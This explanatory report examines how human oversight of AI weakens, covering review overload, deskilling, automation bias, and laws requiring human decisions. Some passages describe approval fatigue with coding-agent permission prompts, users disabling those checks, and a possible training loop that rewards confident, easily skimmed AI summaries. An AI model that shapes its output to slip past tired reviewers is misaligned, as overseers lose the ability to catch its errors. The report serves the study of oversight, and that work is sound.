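Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary job. Naam uses self-reported data from OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

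Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors are unfamiliar with the project, like new employees, and a specialist who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. The benchmark tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they leave out work such as asking colleagues what a customer meant.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests submitted by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

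AI probably did not cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain at the April 2026 level of use. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and some other statistical methods gave smaller effects. But developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

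Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The following table applies the human-review percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, so its figures are approximate.

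| Human review | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but nine times as many changes went through without any human review. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Still, the median reviewer continued to write about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

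Careful review also became slower. The slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment had taken at least 63 hours from first draft to acceptance. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall delays shrank again because the company sent fewer changes through this kind of review.

The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the study found that they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the earlier reviews had caught few serious faults, or the automated ones caught most of them. Faults may also have remained hidden, since these measures don't cover security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude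 only that quality did not drop suddenly.

This company paid for unlimited AI tools and had a public target, so its experience may be unusual. Open-source software, which anyone can inspect and propose changes to, shows some similar patterns. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code submitted 67.5% of these requests and faced less scrutiny than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects.

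A large increase in code may lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because 180% is the top of a range. Review may be one bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest, but testing and deciding what to build also take time. Limited demand for more software may be another constraint, as the flat downloads suggest.

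### When output doubles and reviewers do not

In a hypothetical firm, five reviewers each spend five hours a day checking code. Each change takes 30 minutes to check, so together they can check 50 a day. Developers submit 40 changes a day, and 5% of these contain a serious fault. A full review catches 60% of the faults.

Delays become a problem even before the team runs out of capacity. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, queueing theory gives a simple approximation for the average time from submission to approval, which treats the whole team as one fast reviewer:

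average time in days = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

A change takes a tenth of a working day with 40 arrivals and a whole day with 49. The reviewers can still handle every change, but a rise in output of less than a quarter has made the delay ten times as long.

AI then doubles the developers' output to 80 changes a day, more than the reviewers can handle. The reviewers could let a backlog grow, spend less than 19 minutes on each change, or leave 30 changes a day unreviewed. The table shows the results after ten working days, assuming the shorter review catches 45% of faults.

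| Response | Changes reviewed | Changes waiting | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 400 of 400 | 0 | 8 |
| Backlog | 500 of 800 | 300 | 10 |
| Thinner review | 800 of 800 | 0 | 22 |
| Dropped review | 500 of 800 | 0 | 25 |

Letting the backlog grow results in the fewest faults getting through, but a new change now waits six days for review, and the wait grows by six days every fortnight. Most firms with competitors would not tolerate that for long. Under the other two responses, about three times as many faults get through as before the increase, even though AI-written changes are no worse than human ones in this example.

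Dropping reviews works better if the firm can identify the risky changes. Suppose software selects 500 changes that contain 35 of the 40 faults. Full review of those changes catches 21 faults, so 19 of the 40 get through, fewer than under thinner review. But a requirement that a human decide on every change would prohibit this selective approach while allowing thinner review, which lets more faults through but has a person sign off on every change. The firm could also hire three more reviewers, giving it exactly enough capacity for the incoming changes, or ask developers to spend some of the time AI saves them on reviewing one another's code.

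### When AI leads the research

AI companies are automating parts of their own research, including choices that their staff used to make. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic defines leading as doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects the model's course and approves the result. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

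The definition of a human in the loop includes a person who approves the result without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An OpenAI researcher wrote that he barely looks at raw code. Both have jobs that include checking the work, but two remarks aren't enough to establish how common this is.

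An outside investigation by METR gives some support to the claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain and that AI mostly assisted people instead of working alone. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

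Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Another limitation is that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

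*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. In the code-review example, 40 changes a day need 20 hours of review and get it, so there is no gap. At 80 changes a day, the work needs 40 hours of review but the team has only 25, which leaves a gap of 15 hours a day.

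Chan and colleagues describe several ways in which automation can widen this gap. AI produces more experiments and code to check, and its mistakes may be harder for people to notice. A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people to do the checking, and those who remain may lose skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. If research goes faster, a single decision may also lead to a larger jump in capability. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that people would have less time to check each successive model before it starts helping to build the next one.

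Automation can also narrow the gap. AI systems keep extensive logs, people can monitor them continuously in ways that employees would not accept, and if AI does the routine coding, researchers could spend more time on review. But a company may use the saved hours to run more experiments, which would increase the need for oversight. At the software company He and colleagues studied, automated tools expanded review coverage while human attention per change fell. The study didn't measure how many faults the tools caught, so it doesn't show whether the gap widened.

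### Directors and automated subordinates

Directors of a large company can't verify every invoice, so company law generally lets them rely on subordinates' work unless they have reason for suspicion. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that this permission could extend to software.

Fagan imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. The board must decide whether human specialists should check the updates. While the specialists are better than the software, a careful board might insist that they do. Once the software is better, Fagan thinks directors could probably meet their duties by making sure it stays better, which might take little more than confirming that someone has installed the latest version. He compares this to an accountant who doesn't verify a calculator's sums by hand.

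The comparison with a calculator is weaker for a system that makes judgments. A calculator's answer can be checked definitively, but a board may struggle to show that software interprets an ambiguous tax rule better than a specialist does. Someone has to keep comparing the software with competent people or verified results to know that it is still better. A company that has dismissed its specialists may be unable to make that comparison. A board also relies partly on an employee's honesty, and she can lose her job or licence if she deceives the board.

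Fagan is predicting how the duties will develop, and he notes legal limits. The legal scholar Katja Langenbucher holds that a board that delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. That rule keeps people on the board but doesn't require a person at each step below it. A company could comply even if its directors were approving software-written reports on decisions made by other software.

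### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms need fewer people to produce the same work, beginners may be affected first. *No Widespread Displacement*, a Stanford study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap can result from hiring fewer beginners as well as from dismissals. Railroads eventually reduced the number of firemen in a similar way, by not replacing those who left. The study did not find a similar loss of jobs across the economy.

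Remote work is another possible explanation. People can do many of the exposed jobs, such as programming, from home, and employers may avoid hiring beginners when no experienced colleague is nearby to train them. Young workers would then have lost ground even without AI. An earlier, 2025 version of the Stanford study found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole decline, which makes remote work less convincing as the only cause, but it could still explain part of the gap.

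He and colleagues found no clear difference between junior and senior engineers in how much AI raised their output. A firm might still hire fewer juniors if it expects AI to do the simple tasks they used to learn on. This saves money now but reduces the later supply of reviewers. Suppose a firm has 60 reviewers, loses five a year, and takes six years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring beginners today, its existing trainees will fill every vacancy for six years. The number of reviewers will then fall by five a year, to 40 by the tenth year, and beginners hired at that point would not become reviewers until the sixteenth.

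## How human review works in public agencies and clinics

Courts, welfare offices and hospitals often must have a person make the decision, whereas the software company in the previous section could let changes through without human review. Records of what these human decision-makers do are less complete than the laboratory evidence, and most are discouraging.

### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

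*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 documents from around the world on how people should oversee government algorithms, and sorted them by what they emphasise. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned disputed risk scores in the United States, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or a child to be removed from home.

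| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Any nominal human step gets around the restriction |
| Stress that people keep their discretion | 14 | People tend to override the software in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Twelve of the laws in the first group also let people ask for human review of an automated decision. Green points out that people can use this right only if they know about it, and that a family whose benefit was wrongly stopped goes without the money while it waits for the review.

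The third group comes closest to requiring meaningful review, but Green doubts this is enough. Judges already have the authority to overrule the software. In experiments he cites, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its mistakes. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not eliminate automation bias.

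Some guidance treats decisions as fully automated if the reviewer routinely agrees with the software. This pushes reviewers to disagree more often, which Green thinks is the wrong solution. If the software is right in 95 of 100 cases and an official overrides ten at random to look independent, she will usually reverse nine or ten correct decisions and fix at most one wrong one.

Green's second finding is that if people can't do the checking, a rule that requires it makes a bad tool easier to adopt, because officials can answer every complaint by pointing to the person in charge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useless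 if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the original worry about its accuracy returns.

Green wants agencies to show that both the tool and the reviewer work before they adopt either. He does not want them to let the software decide alone. His case is strongest against the error-prone tools he mostly discusses. When software is very accurate, a weak reviewer adds little, but she also has fewer errors to miss.

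### Police, courts and benefits offices

Police officers in London accepted far too many of a machine's suggestions when they tested live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. According to a report by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray that Green cites, the system produced 42 matches, and the officers judged 26 of them credible enough to act on. Fussey and Murray could confirm only eight of those 26 as correct. The officers' review still had some value, because they rejected the other 16 matches.

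In several jurisdictions, US judges have often erred by overriding algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised the number of people in jail. Some studies also found that judges were harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

Court records make it hard to tell how many of these overrides were mistakes. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have fled or committed a crime. The judge may also have known something that the score left out, such as a threat to a witness. The racial gap is harder to explain away, but researchers still have to assume that the two groups did not differ in ways that only the judge could see.

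Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rough comparison of decisions made with and without staff. From 2013 to 2015 it used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, and it later reviewed about 63,000 of these findings. Of the roughly 40,000 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Employees had played some part in the other 22,600 or so, and 44% of those were still wrong. The employees may not account for the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and they may have received the ones with better evidence.

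In Detroit, human reviewers took the blame for a facial recognition system's error, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect match, in the first known case of its kind in the United States. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who criticized the "[s]loppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

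When 96 of a system's 100 matches are wrong, even an excellent reviewer will pass on mostly errors. If she rejects nine out of ten wrong matches and keeps every right one, she will pass on about ten wrong matches and four right ones. The Detroit officers could certainly have investigated more carefully, as Green accepts, but they had not chosen the tool.

Agencies can also cite human review to defend a tool before anything goes wrong. Austria's public employment service called its software for assessing job seekers objective and precise. When critics objected, the agency said the software offered only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

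### How reviewers lose the ability to review

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, also explains why a competent reviewer may lose her skill. An operator who monitors automatic controls, for example in an industrial plant, rarely practises the job herself, and the more reliable the machine is, the less practice she gets. But she still has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job demands more skill than normal.

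The same decline can happen in an office. A caseworker who checks 50 drafts against the original documents and finds nothing wrong will check the 51st less closely. This is sensible, since each check takes ten minutes and almost never turns up an error. Her employer may also push her to check less. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors make it rational for officials to go along with the system. Spatola, a social psychologist, also reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and then missed even obvious errors.

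Reviewers who pay less attention get less practice and lose skill, which a lighter workload won't restore by itself. This decline can cancel out improvements in the software. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the reviewers catch 12, so eight get through. A new version makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The reviewers now see errors half as often, become less careful and catch only two, so eight still get through.

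Psychologists have studied for decades how attention fades during monitoring and how people lose track of a process they only watch. There is much less evidence that using AI at work causes a lasting loss of skill, and the main study of it comes from medicine.

### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by planning steps and using other software. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer".

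The user of an AI agent wants the task finished but also has to decide whether each step is safe, and these goals conflict. To judge safety well, she would need to follow the agent's plan, written reasoning, tool use and tool results, which arrive faster than she can read. Mitchell and colleagues report that some experienced developers take shortcuts instead, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes automatic tests.

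Many AI agents also ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving." Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

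*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic AI check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

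The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Having a person review the commands that the check let through would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who get through 50 requests may be the ones who click without reading. The testers also weren't risking their own code. The experiment came from a company that was announcing a product change the results supported. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team users, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

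Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. Anthropic's figures suggest that users have adapted by getting rid of the requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version of its agent had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

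Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed all of it. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings and may count an approval as a sign of success. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

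The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible growths on the screen. The system was then active on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly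 28 years' experience.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. At that difference, doctors would find an adenoma in 60 fewer people per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, differences that push the rate in opposite directions. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

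The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. They found eight cancers in the later period and six in the earlier one, too few for a useful comparison.

Scheduling AI days and non-AI days helps to balance the later patients against one another, but not against the patients who came before the AI, so the study is less like a randomised experiment than it looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the season and a general trend over time as other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points to the workload. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried or tired doctors may find less. Osmani also doubts that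 anyone loses a skill built over 27 years in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

A Norwegian trial supports that suggestion. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

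| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed clearly from their starting points, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise. That excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but not a smaller one, though the two studies used different measures.

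The Norwegian trial could have missed some deskilling. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group was also still learning, and the average examination in the last phase took place about 17 months after the average one in the first, so gains from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss of skill.

Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marker might search less on days when it is off, and go back to searching as before after a few weeks without it.

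If the effect is temporary, a hospital's staff could recover from it during a year without AI, but they would have less chance to do so during an afternoon without it. Even a temporary effect would be little reassurance about human review, because a person whose job is to check a machine is always working under the conditions of the Polish study. Neither study measured how well people notice when the AI is wrong, which is the task a human-decision requirement usually assigns.

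### When reviewers catch errors

The clearest counterexample in Green's survey comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. Software shows them a risk score for each family. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, and that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

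These workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history, so a score that didn't fit this information stood out. They also knew that, under county policy, the score did not dictate the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary these conditions one at a time, so it is uncertain which mattered most. The fault was also a fairly easy test of human review, because an accidentally wrong score is more noticeable than a plausible score with a slight, consistent bias.

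Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, according to Anthropic. A plan concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does, and she doesn't have to approve one every minute. Some users will have changed their minds, so not every rejection corrects an error. But the gap suggests that people who routinely approve commands can still exercise judgment when they are equipped to answer the question.

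Reviewers probably need time too, but time alone isn't enough. Recchia's participants had time and an internet connection, and still ended up more confident in wrong answers. The Allegheny workers, unlike them, had evidence that did not come from the machine, and they got it in the ordinary course of their job, before they had any reason to suspect a mistake.

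## Laws that require a human decision

Legislatures that require a human decision have to settle which decisions the law covers, how far an organisation must rely on a machine before the duty applies, what the human must be able to do, and who can enforce the law. A law can be strict on three of these points and still offer little protection if it is weak on the fourth.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

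The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This would normally cover a refused loan but not a personalised advertisement.

Under Article 22, an organisation may still leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Human review therefore often comes after the machine has decided, and only for people who ask.

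The word "solely" is the law's weak point. The European guidelines against fabricated human involvement stop a bank from relying on a clerk who approves every refusal, but credit bureaus argued instead that they only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the bureau did not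 make the decision.

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for two companies to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them, but it does not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the article to apply. Article 22 probably applies if a poor score leads to refusal in 95% of cases, but this is much less certain at 60%. A lender could also try to escape the rule by having its staff depart from the score more often. This could replace correct decisions with wrong ones, as Green warned about similar guidance.

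The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a clerk's routine approval should not be enough. But it leaves "meaningful" largely undefined and lets ministers specify what qualifies.

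In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would clarify that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

California's privacy rules have a similar trigger. From 1 January 2027, they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). A company stays outside these rules if a human reviewer understands and evaluates the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise it must generally let people opt out, unless it offers them a human appeal or fits a narrower exception for some employment decisions. The rules apply only to businesses that the state's privacy act covers (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

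### Primary reliance

California has a separate law for firing and disciplining employees, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, a year earlier. The version of SB 7 analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required employers to notify workers before using software for most decisions other than hiring. It would also have banned some tools for predicting workers' behaviour and prohibited employers from relying solely or primarily on software for dismissals. Newsom objected that the notice requirements were unfocused and would cover harmless tools.

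SB 947 started out narrower than SB 7 and then lost more of its provisions. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of successive versions. Early versions let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The final law removes that right to sue and entitles workers only to a description of the data. Lawmakers also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the usual term for shutting a gig worker out of an app. The law has no express exemption for gig workers, but it protects them only if they legally count as employees.

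SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies *primarily* on the system, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. The law does not define "primarily relies", as an article for employers in the National Law Review notes.

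### One dismissal under SB 947

Suppose a warehouse in Fresno employs 400 people. Its software scores them each week from their scanner logs and recommends dismissing anyone who scores below 50 three weeks in a row. In August 2027 it flags 12 people, including Elena, whose latest score is 41. Her manager, Mark, spends three minutes reviewing her score and 12 minutes reading her personnel file, which lists five late arrivals and includes a supervisor's note that her work is average. He dismisses Elena and nine of the other 11.

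Mark did not rely solely on the software, since he read Elena's file. He can also say he did not rely on it primarily, because he spent most of his time on other evidence and gave her late arrivals more weight. But he would not have opened the file if the software had not flagged her. If 30 other employees were late as often and kept their jobs, the score explains why Elena lost hers. Mark also followed 10 of the 12 recommendations, which suggests the software influenced him strongly.

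A court could define primary reliance by the time Mark spent, the weight he gave each piece of evidence, or what would have happened without the score. The first test would probably favour the employer and the last would favour Elena. She is entitled to corroboration, a written notice and a description of her data only if the employer relied primarily on the score. Otherwise, she may never learn that the software played a part.

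The law helps Elena by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the law's requirements. But Elena, or an official acting on her complaint, first has to find out that the system exists.

A drafting error could also let the employer argue that the burden doesn't shift in a termination case. The burden shifts once a system "was used to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision". That phrase omits termination and keeps "deactivation", a word that lawmakers deleted elsewhere. A court might well read termination into it, because the rest of the sentence refers to a "disciplinary or termination decision", but Elena's lawyer would have to persuade the court to do so.

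Even an employer that complied fully could dismiss Elena because of a faulty score. Suppose her scanner kept losing its connection and recorded the gaps as idle time. The law allows Mark to corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the score. He opens the log, sees 90 idle minutes per shift and concludes that the software was right. Agarwal's radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated two readings of one X-ray as independent evidence. Counting the parcels Elena packed or talking to her supervisor might have exposed the fault, but the law lists such sources only as options.

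California's privacy rules might not apply to the dismissal at all, because Mark spent his 15 minutes looking at other information and had the power to keep her in her job.

### Material influence

In Colorado, *Senate Bill 26-189* would almost certainly cover Elena's dismissal. The law was signed in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about employment, education, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. To meet that standard, a system's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

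Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that a company cannot avoid the law by having someone check every output. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of software that ranks several hundred job applicants. If a manager mainly interviews those at the top, the ranking may have materially influenced the result even though the manager chose whom to hire.

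The law's scope is wide, but its requirements are limited. A company must give notice before using the system, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. A human has to reconsider the case only if the person affected asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes how the state's Department of Law interpreted that phrase in rules it adopted on 19 November. The relevant factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost of review, whether review is technically feasible and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence.

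The right could become weaker as more people use it, because the total cost of reviews rises. Suppose a company rejects 10,000 rental applicants a year and a review costs $30 in staff time. If 5% of those applicants ask for one, the company pays $15,000. If half do, it pays $150,000 and has a better argument that reviewing every case is unreasonable. Under the staffing factor, a company that has dismissed its experienced reviewers could also cite their absence as a reason to refuse. Regulators could reject that excuse when the company caused the shortage.

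An August draft of the rules was stricter about severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. It reversed the presumption for these cases, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

The law also has large gaps in coverage. It lists public benefits among its subjects, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law believes the act does not bind state and local governments. A state benefits office could therefore refuse a claim without owing the claimant a review under this act. Most healthcare organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt except as employers, and many insurers can comply by following a separate insurance statute.

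### The reviewer's powers

Colorado has one of the more demanding definitions of meaningful review. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. She must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's answer. In Elena's case, this would be a stronger reason to look beyond the score than SB 947 provides, although an employer might argue that the scanner log is itself primary evidence.

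Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

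Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. If a benefits office lets software decide claims, it may be enough for a trained official to monitor the system and be able to intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR could also apply to these decisions, in which case the office would have to comply with both.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. If each reviewer wrongly accepts half of the false matches, a quarter get past both when their mistakes are independent, but half do when the same lookalikes fool both. The second reviewer's value therefore depends on whether she has different evidence from the first or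 looks at the same two photographs.

Professional rules avoid the problem of defining reliance by making a named person responsible for the work. The State Bar of California said in 2023 guidance that lawyers cannot delegate their professional judgment to AI, and the state has recently limited how far they may delegate core work to it. A lawyer is responsible for a brief however she produced it. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had chosen the AI tool himself and could have looked up the quotations, so he was not a moral crumple zone like the Detroit police officers.

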